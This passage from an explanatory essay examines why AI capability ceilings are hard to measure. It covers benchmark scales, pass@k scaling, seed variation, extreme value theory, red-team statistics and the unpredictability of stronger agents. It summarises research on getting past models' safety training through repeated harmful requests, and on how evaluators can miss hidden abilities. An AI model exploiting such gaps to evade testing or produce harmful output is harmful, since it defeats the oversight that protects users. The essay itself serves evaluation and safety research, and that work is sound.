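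Lewis uses this to question the acceleration that both the ECI and the time horizon appear to show around 2024. Benchmarks released since the start of that year have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer models are good at. METR's suite combines very short tasks with a separate set of longer ones, and models reached the longer ones at about the same time. The two scales may therefore agree because they share a distortion. Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive.

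The best reply is that distances can have a definite meaning if they refer to particular tasks. In the formula 1/(1 + t/h), the odds of success are h/t, so doubling the horizon h doubles the odds on every task. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the formula fits and found one region where it fails. They also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours, and the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore measure the odds of success on METR's tasks fairly well, even if "hours" is the wrong name for its units.

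Lewis anticipates this reply and calls such a scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because success on test questions isn't the same as ability. The two can differ a lot in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

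The reply is enough for someone with a specific concern. A company that wants to know whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack needs the odds of success on that kind of task, not a unit of general capability. The reply doesn't help with the question of how far AI could rise above the human range, because answering that requires measuring a distance in general ability. Lewis compares the situation to early thermometers, which disagreed with one another until physicists had a theory of temperature. No equivalent theory of intelligence exists, and there may never be one.

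### Scales built on task demands

METR's scale also has a limit that better statistics can't remove. A task has a human completion time only if some human can complete it. So the scale can include a task that takes an expert a month, but not a problem that the best experts could never solve.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and colleagues have proposed an approach called universal psychometrics, which derives a task's difficulty from the task itself instead of from how people do on it. An IQ score, by contrast, ranks someone against other people. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98% of people, but we can learn little about a machine from such a rank. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a small program with no general intelligence could get ordinary human scores on several IQ tests.

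Hernández-Orallo had tried an alternative in the late 1990s, using puzzles in which people continue a series of letters. He calculated each puzzle's difficulty from the complexity of its simplest rule, using a practical variant of Kolmogorov complexity. People solved fewer puzzles as the calculated difficulty rose, so the measure matched how hard people found the puzzles, even though it wasn't based on their results. A computer could also generate puzzles far too complex for any person and place them on the same scale.

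Few valuable tasks have a difficulty that anyone can calculate like this. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary benchmarks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote criteria for 18 scales, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. They then had a language model use the criteria to rate questions from 63 tasks. A tested model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

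The result is a profile instead of a single number, which suits systems that are far above people in some respects and below them in others. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that the profiles could predict success on individual questions, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks. A profile also helps to explain failures, such as whether a model missed a chemistry question because it lacked reasoning ability or because it lacked knowledge of chemistry.

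Zhou and colleagues say their scales don't saturate, since a more demanding question is always possible, but the tests themselves still can. If a model answers the most demanding questions available, its result is a lower bound, as it was for the ten 16-hour tasks. Someone also has to judge how demanding each question is, which gets harder when the question is beyond every available judge's abilities.

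### The cost of harder tests

Harder tasks can restore an upper bound, but they are increasingly expensive to make. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. AI models had nearly saturated it about a year later. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, the attempts alone would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Failed attempts wouldn't provide completion times, so some tasks would need more than two people.

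New tests also take time to build, and models may saturate a test before it is ready. METR's larger suite came out in January 2026, just over three months before the notice about unreliable measurements appeared. Testing each new model then takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the agent cheated in any runs.

It is also unclear whether tasks would keep getting harder as they got longer. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems take a thousand hours, but METR counts them as one-hour tasks because many people could work on them at once. Cotra suspects that many months-long software projects are similar, since a team can divide them into pieces that take a few weeks. A mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture may have a true year-long task, but such tasks seem rare.

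If most long projects divide this easily, an AI system that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some copies assigning work and others doing it. Its time horizon would then no longer limit what it could achieve. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project into independent pieces might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. That might be a better guide to difficulty, but timing a whole team would make each human attempt even more expensive.

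## Predicting abilities whose distribution is unknown

Once a model has completed the hardest tasks on a scale, any claim about its ceiling is a guess about results nobody has observed. An average and a typical spread aren't enough to make that guess. Suppose scores on a test average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. If they follow a bell curve, about one score in 30,000 will be above 160. If they follow a common heavy-tailed curve with the same average and standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), about one in 320 will. A sample of 50 scores would probably contain none that high in either case, so it wouldn't show which curve is right.

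Nobody knows how ability is distributed across possible AI systems, across the problems one system might face, or across the models one training procedure might produce.

### No reference population for machines

Human test-takers belong to one species, so a psychologist can test a few thousand people and estimate how common a given score is among the rest. AI models have no such population. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that models aren't independent draws from a distribution, because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones. Models also share much of their training data, and developers aim for high scores on known benchmarks. The average and spread of the last 100 models' scores are therefore a poor guide to the next model's score.

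If we have no population to work from and treat every level of ability as equally likely, our prediction depends on the units we choose. Suppose a machine's proofreading speed could be anywhere from one page a day to a million, and people's speeds run from 10 to 100. The table shows where the machine's speed would probably fall under three assumptions that each look neutral.

| Treated as equally likely | Below the human range | Within it | Above it |
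|---|---|---|---|
| Every speed in pages per day | under 0.001% | 0.009% | 99.99% |
| Every time per page | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Every tenfold increase in speed | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Assuming a flat distribution over speed makes it nearly certain that the machine will be faster than everyone, while assuming one over time per page makes it nearly certain that it won't, even though the two measures contain the same information. The third assumption, which is flat in the logarithm of speed, gives the same answer for both measures. But it still depends on the limits: if the highest possible speed were a million times greater, the chance of landing in the human range would fall from 17% to 8%. It also needs a scale with a true zero, which proofreading speed has, so it can't be applied to mathematical ability, which doesn't even have agreed intervals.

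This matters for Sotala's argument that it would be a coincidence if more intelligence stopped helping at exactly the human level. A speed in the human range would be extremely unlikely if every speed were equally likely, but would have a one-in-six chance under the logarithmic assumption. Neither assumption takes into account that language models learn from human writing, which might make levels near the human range more likely than either implies.

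Averages can mislead even when the units are clear. Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty grows so fast under exponential growth that a mean or median forecast may be of little use for decisions. Suppose effective compute is equally likely to grow fivefold or twentyfold a year, instead of the tenfold they estimate. Over ten years, it would grow about ten-million-fold or ten-trillion-fold. The average, about five-trillion-fold, is half a million times too high in the slower case.

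### Whether abilities rise together

Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of exceeding the best human at each of ten abilities. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that it exceeds the best human at all of them is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 50%. Assuming the abilities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair gives 9%, and 0.8 gives about 23%.

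Existing models' benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a mean correlation of 0.79 in leaderboard data from July 2026 for 96 model configurations scored on each of 12 benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in those scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. According to Krakauer, one dimension usually accounts for 40 to 60% in people.

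Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of all ages because both increase with age, but a tall ten-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models correlate more strongly for the same reason. Zhu tried to remove the effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the data were too limited to rule out no change. Zhu also describes an earlier analysis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), in which adjusting for the models' size instead reduced the mean correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

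The link between abilities may also be weakening. Krakauer found that one dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained just four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Saturation could also produce it, because scores that are all close to 100% vary too little to correlate strongly with scores on another test.

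Some of the variation that a single dimension leaves out is systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same kind of single-number model as the Epoch Capabilities Index, acknowledges that one model can be better at coding and another at understanding images. Zhu measured how much this matters by predicting each benchmark from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor model explained 81%. With methods based on decision trees, however, the simple average did better.

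Even if benchmark scores are perfectly correlated, models can have a very jagged profile. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 on a vision test and 60, 75 and 90 on a law exam, while the best human scores 95 in vision and 85 in law. The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, but the best model beats every human in law and is far behind the best human in vision. Jaggedness depends on how models compare with people, but benchmark correlations are calculated only from the models' scores. We therefore can't use Epoch AI's 0.73 in the calculation about ten abilities to get the chance of an all-round superhuman machine. The correlations do suggest that if we treated the abilities as independent, our estimate of that chance would be much too low.

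There is plenty of evidence that ability profiles are jagged. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) assessed AI systems in ten areas taken from a theory of human cognitive abilities and found very uneven results. Some strengths also hid weaknesses. For example, a system that can search a large collection of documents may appear to have a good memory even if it can't retain anything new.

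AI ability is also uneven within a single kind of work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Even if a model is very good on average, its users may have no way of knowing whether it will do badly on their next task.

### The same average with different limits

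An average success rate can also conceal how much a model would gain from repeated attempts. Consider three imaginary models that each solve 10% of the problems in a test when they have one attempt at each:

- The even model has a 10% chance on every problem.
- The varied model has a different chance on each problem, and the chances follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare.
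- The all-or-nothing model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest.

The table shows each model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. For the varied model, pass@k is k/(k + 9).

| Attempts per problem | Even | Varied | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 10% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 10% |

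An evaluator who gives each model every problem only once can't tell these models apart. A second attempt would identify the all-or-nothing model, which would solve 10% of the problems both times. The even model would solve 1% both times and the varied model 1.8%, so telling those two apart would take many problems.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts improved the results of real language models, all weak by today's standards. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a sample of competition-style maths problems on the first attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. On a set of programming problems, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1%. But every Pythia model, including one about 75 times the size of Pythia-160M, scored zero on the programming problems even after 10,000 attempts at each.

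Pythia-160M's 57% score probably overstates its mathematical ability. The scoring checked only the final answer, and in 10,000 attempts a model can reach a short answer by luck. Brown and colleagues note that, in principle, a model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing will eventually solve every problem. A ceiling on what a model can occasionally solve is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts.

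Someone also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each maths problem instead of 100, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which software chose a correct final answer, by majority vote or by scoring the candidates, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Why the hardest problems control the curve

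Brown and colleagues noticed that the gains from repeated attempts often followed a power law, a curve on which each doubling of the number of attempts has the same proportional effect. This was surprising because success on any single problem should come much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems behave this way. They studied Pythia models on 128 maths problems and leading models on 159 requests for harmful content, where "success" meant getting past the model's safety training.

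The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. A model soon solves the easy ones, so the problems left after many attempts are mostly those on which its chance is tiny. In the varied model, the unsolved share after k attempts is 9/(k + 9). For large k this is about 9/k, so doubling the attempts halves the number of unsolved problems. More generally, if the chances follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to

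k^(−α)

When α is 0.5, problems with tiny chances are more common, and it takes four times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the chances pile up near zero in this way.

This also explained why Llama 3 8B, after many attempts, resisted harmful requests much less well than a power law would predict. The researchers had got past its safeguards on every request, so there was no group of extremely difficult requests to slow the decline in its resistance.

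If the hardest problems control the curve, a forecast should start from the distribution of difficulty. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasting methods using data with 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The usual method plots pass@k for small values of k on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line through the points. Its forecasts were poor, and sometimes put the share of problems solved above 100%. One reason is that the curve's slope may change as k grows. The points also aren't independent, since they all come from the same attempts.

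Kazdan and colleagues instead assumed that the chances follow a beta distribution and looked for the α and β that best explained how many times the model had solved each problem. They also spent most of their attempts on the problems with the fewest successes, because the forecast is about the same whether an easy problem has a 25% or a 75% chance of being solved. Their predictions were the closest to the real results across the models and datasets they tried.

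The method can't find a ceiling below 100%, because it assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem. Given data from the all-or-nothing model, it would still predict that the model would eventually solve every problem. The data can't easily correct this, since 10,000 failures in a row are expected if a problem is impossible, but also quite likely if the chance of success on each attempt is one in 30,000. Kazdan and colleagues say they couldn't measure chances below about one in 10,000, and that developers with hundreds of millions of users need forecasts for far more attempts than they could test.

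The calculation also treats each attempt as independent of earlier ones. An agent that reads its error messages and tries something different may succeed much sooner than forecast, and further training can change the chance of success on each attempt.

### Variation between training runs

A released model is one of many that the same training procedure could have produced. Training starts from random initial values and usually presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, and a different seed gives a different model. Most published comparisons between small and large models use one training run at each size.

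Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to see how much the random seed matters. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't, although they differed only in their seed.

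An average describes results badly when they fall into separate clusters. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, then tested them on sentences that showed whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned a simpler, incorrect rule. An average of 70% for the six-layer models would not have been close to a typical model's score.

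The split can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose that 20% of small models and 80% of larger ones learn a skill, with the share rising gradually in between. A developer who trains ten small models has an 89% chance that at least one learns the skill. But a developer who trains only one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, and might wrongly conclude that the skill requires the larger size.

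Some researchers have argued that sudden jumps in ability are mostly an effect of strict scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Zhao and colleagues checked this with a measure that changes smoothly, based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and still found the two groups.

The researchers also found some real minimum sizes. Models with only one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, while some models with three layers did. Because only some three-layer models succeeded, one such model's failure would have been weak evidence of a limit. The one-layer models failed repeatedly across many seeds and widths, which is much stronger evidence that their design has a limit.

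Nobody has repeated this experiment with the largest models, because each run costs too much. Zhao and colleagues' closest attempt used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They reset its last layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of the data was multiple-choice questions, some runs scored almost zero on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The low-scoring runs hadn't learned to answer in the required format, so most of the split had little to do with knowledge. A model three times the size reached at least the guessing level in every run. Larger models may therefore vary less on skills well within their reach, but they could still vary on skills just beyond it.

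### Estimating an endpoint from the highest results

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how far the highest values of something can go. It uses only the most extreme observations, so it doesn't require knowing the whole distribution. For a wide range of distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow

P(X > x, given that X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

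where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the distribution has a heavy tail and no maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), which falls quickly but never reaches zero. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum at

u − σ/ξ

In principle, this is what someone looking for a capability ceiling needs, but the maximum is extremely sensitive to ξ. If u = 0 and σ = 1, the maximum is 10 when ξ is −0.1 and 20 when ξ is −0.05, and there is no maximum when ξ is zero. These cases look almost the same in real data. Out of 100 observations above the threshold, we would expect about three to exceed 3 in the first case, four in the second and five in the third. If the true value of ξ were −0.1, it would take roughly 300 observations above the threshold to rule out zero with 95% confidence.

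Athletics has enough data to make the method worth trying. In 2008, the statisticians John Einmahl and Jan Magnus estimated the "ultimate world record" in events such as the 100 metres, using top athletes' best performances rather than the trend in records over time. Their estimates describe what is possible under current conditions, including the equipment and the rules on drugs, so a better running shoe could change the limit.

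Maximum ability is much harder to predict for AI than for athletes. Thousands of athletes with similar bodies have competed under nearly the same rules, while there are few leading AI models, and developers keep changing how they build them. Athletes' times are also measured in seconds, whereas on an AI benchmark the choice of scale can decide whether a maximum exists. A percentage score can't exceed 100, but the logistic formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index maps a score of 100% to infinite capability.

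The theory has been more useful for the narrower problem of predicting rare behaviour by an existing model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a model that had refused every dangerous request in a small test would also refuse when it received far more requests. They calculated the probability that each request would work, rather than only recording whether it had, and for most requests this probability was tiny but not zero.

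Jones and colleagues then measured how the highest probability grew with the number of requests. Their method assumes that the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests increases tenfold. Suppose the most effective of 100 requests has a probability of e^(−8), or 0.03%, and the most effective of 1,000 has a probability of e^(−4), or 1.8%. The exponent has halved, so the most effective of 10,000 should have a probability of e^(−2), or 14%, and the most effective of 100,000 should reach e^(−1), or 37%. In practice, they fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in the test.

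They tried this on several Claude models, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also fitted a bell curve to all the results, after the same transformation, and used its average and standard deviation to predict the extremes. Across all their test sizes, that approach underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest values. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

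The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, but popular models receive billions. They also depend on later requests resembling the ones in the test, whereas a real attacker would change tactics after each refusal. Like the forecasts of pass@k, they can't be used to show that something is impossible, because Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is zero, which means the predicted probability always approaches 100% as the number of requests grows.

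## What a failed test can prove

A model that fails a test may still be able to succeed under other conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of behaviour can set a lower bound on an ability but not an upper one, however many times the model fails.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because evaluators can't tell when they have seen its best performance. For example, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one type of software flaw from 5% to 71%. Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, says evaluators also have no principled way to measure how hard they have tried.

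A model may learn while it works. Suppose a cyberattack takes five skills, and a model narrowly fails a test of each one. If it can learn from examples in its input, it might pick up what it lacks partway through the attack. Evaluators also have to think of an ability before they can test for it. A language model trained partly on genetic data might notice a biological threat that no human expert has considered.

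Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. People can misuse only the abilities they can bring out, so evaluators don't need to find the model's true limit if they can get more out of it than any attacker could. A developer can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training and letting them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The exception doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found.

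All this rules out proof, but a long run of failures is still evidence, and statisticians can calculate how much.

### No successes in 100 attempts

Suppose a model fails a task in all 100 attempts. If it had a 3% chance of success on each attempt, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 3%. After n attempts with no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

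A 3% limit on the success rate is not very reassuring if many people use the model, because it still allows about 300 successes in 10,000 attempts. To be confident that the model succeeds less than once per 10,000 attempts on average, an evaluator would need to see about 30,000 failures in a row.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The table's middle column shows how many trials without any harmful output an evaluator needs to rule out a given harm rate with 95% confidence. The last column shows how many the evaluator needs to shift the odds tenfold towards a rate half as high.

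| Harm rate | Trials to rule it out | Trials to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none can rule out 1 in 1,000. Kaur concludes that existing tests are informative about common harms and nearly useless for rare, catastrophic ones.

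A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can be strong or weak evidence, depending on which harm rates are being compared. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model produces no harmful responses, the lower rate becomes about 14 times as likely as the higher one. Even a single harmful response would favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result makes the lower one only about 1.3 times as likely.

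These limits are upper bounds only on how often something happens in a particular kind of test. A harm rate also combines a system's ability to cause harm with its tendency to do so.

### The conditions behind the 3%

The rule of three covers only further attempts of the same kind, which means the same tasks, the same effort and the same conditions. It also assumes that the attempts are independent. Test writers often produce many requests by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

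1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of requests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests are worth only about 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

It isn't always obvious what counts as one attempt. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur also gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Four of the 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal, but Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. The published numbers therefore don't show how often a user would receive a harmful response.

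The effort put into a test is hard to measure, so Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose a team of testers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds shift by nine to one towards its being acceptable. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure shifts the odds by only 1.5 to one.

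According to Kaur, laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how well their procedures work on them. Evaluators can't check their procedures this way when they are looking for an ability that no model has yet shown, because they can't build a reference model that has it.

The requirement that the tasks be the same causes the most trouble. A model that refused every harmful request in English but answered every one in Welsh would pass an English test, whatever its harm rate among Welsh speakers. Kaur compared the requests in two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The real queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble actual attacks.

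### Testing across many environments

An evaluator could try to solve this problem by testing in every environment where people will use the model. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, calculated how many tests that would take. If m environments have nothing in common, measuring the average error in each to within ε takes a number of tests at least proportional to

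m / ε²

Measuring one success rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 trials, so 100 unrelated environments would take about 40,000. Looking only for the worst environment takes no fewer trials, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which one that is.

Overlap between environments can make testing much cheaper. Suppose that all the questions come from one pool, and each environment uses a different half of it. The evaluator can draw questions from the whole pool and count each answer towards every environment that uses that question. In general, this method needs a number of tests proportional to

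(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong result and V measures how far the most unusual environment departs from the pool. When each environment uses half of the pool, V is at most 1, however many environments there are. Going from 100 environments to 10,000 then less than doubles the number of tests. But the calculation assumes that the evaluator knows every environment in advance, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

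An average also can't establish some claims, such as that a program never makes an arithmetic mistake or that a model can never write a working cyberattack. Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can't, in general, establish such claims either. They compare a program that outputs 0 for every input with one that outputs 1 for a short run of consecutive inputs at a random position and 0 for the rest. Suppose there are about a trillion possible inputs (2^40) and the run contains 2,001 of them. An evaluator who tests 137 million inputs has at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the run, and will otherwise see no difference between the programs.

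The proof holds whether an output of 1 stands for a mistake or for a success at something dangerous. Knowing that the program is simple doesn't help, since the second program only has to check whether its input lies between two numbers. The result is compatible with the rule of three. After 137 million random tests with no 1s, the evaluator can be confident that fewer than about two inputs in 100 million produce a 1. In a set of a trillion, that still allows about 24,000 such inputs.

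Some programs have a structure that makes testing nearly conclusive. One type checks whether an odd number of certain switches are on. Any two different programs of this type disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss a faulty one about once in a million times. Nobody knows of a similar structure in language models. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, but they haven't proved it.

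### The limits of the evaluator's perception

More tests don't help if the evaluator can't see the differences that matter. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the axiom that input affects an agent's behaviour only through what the agent perceives. If two inputs look identical to an agent, it has to respond to both in the same way. Evaluators are agents too, so they have to give the same verdict on any two things they can't tell apart.

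In one of Mahran's examples, the inputs are worked solutions to problems. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, which makes 20 kinds. The judge reads only the final answer and so perceives only ten kinds. It shows each solution to a model and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as what it sent. Three models take the test:

- Model A reads both the reasoning and the answer, and it passes.
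- Model B reads only the answer, and it also passes.
- Model C reads only the answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3. It gives the same reply to both, so it must fail on one of them.

The judge can't tell A from B. A pass shows that a model makes all ten distinctions the judge makes, but not whether it makes more. Mahran proves that this holds for any test the evaluator can grade, provided every question has an acceptable reply.

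Harder problems or better tools for the models wouldn't raise the floor, because the judge would still read only the final answers. A judge that also read the reasoning would raise it, since A could pass its test and B couldn't. But the new judge would have the same difficulty with a model that detected something else, such as which solutions had the same author.

If C was trying to pass, its failure shows that it confuses 3 and 8. It doesn't show that C is worse than the judge overall, because a model that read the reasoning perfectly but confused 3 and 8 would fail in the same place.

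Mahran acknowledges several limits. The theorem concerns telling things apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that repeats its input word for word passes the judge's test but can't solve anything. The evaluator would have to test every input to be certain of finding every confusion, which isn't feasible. Mahran doesn't calculate how many tests would be enough in practice. The theorem also treats perception as all or nothing, whereas real systems can half-notice a difference.

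Language models also often answer partly at random, so C might pass by luck. Mahran shows that C's chance of passing on both a 3 and an 8 is at most one in four, and that repeating the test a few times makes a lucky pass unlikely.

The theorem matters most when someone has to judge the quality of the work. A reader who can't tell a good philosophical argument from a brilliant one will give both full marks, and reading more arguments from the same model won't help the reader tell them apart. The theorem matters less in mathematics, where a proof-checking program can recognise a valid proof that no person could have found.

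### Predicting the win but not the moves

An older argument is about what a weaker observer can predict about a stronger agent. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI, makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they couldn't have predicted every move, but they knew the program would try to win. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares this to getting a lift to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can't predict the turns but can confidently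 predict the destination.

Knowing the likely moves isn't enough to predict the result. A program could pick its moves at random, using the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer could predict either program's next move equally well, but should expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that reaching a predictable outcome through unpredictable steps had much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball also ends up in the hole after unpredictable bounces. Another replied that the probabilities of the bounces are enough to predict where the ball will end up, while predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he wants to win. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C even though nobody can predict when the heating will come on. The thermostat is a good objection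 to treating a predictable outcome as a sign of great intelligence, since a very simple device can produce one.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

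The proof shows only that people can't predict every decision exactly, and Yampolskiy accepts that they could still do better than chance. For example, *Four Data Science Curveballs* describes chess researchers measuring how often a human player chooses the move that a much stronger engine ranks first. A player who does so has in effect predicted the engine's choice.

The proof also depends on what "smarter" means. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, marks the proof as not rigorous and questions the definition of "superhuman". A system could be smarter than people overall and still be predictable at noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue could find its next move by running it.

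An evaluator can set an upper limit on what a stronger agent can achieve without predicting its moves. The limit on what any opponent can expect to win from the poker program Cepheus, for example, holds however the opponent plays. But that limit depends on the rules of poker, which define every possible move, and nobody has a complete list of the possible moves in breaking into a computer network or persuading an audience. An evaluator who tries to list every possible method and check that the model can't use any of them may miss the one that a stronger agent would choose.

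### Probable limits and necessary abilities

A safety policy may be able to rely on a forecast instead of proof. An evaluator could forecast a range for what people will eventually get a model to do, and call for stronger safeguards if the top of the range crosses a threshold.

Suppose a developer spends $10,000, then $100,000, then $1 million trying to get a model's best score on a test of cyberattacks, and the model scores 40%, 46% and 49%. The gains are shrinking, so the developer might forecast a score of 51% for an attacker who spends $10 million, with a 95% upper limit of 60%. If the dangerous level is 70%, even that upper limit is 10 points below it.

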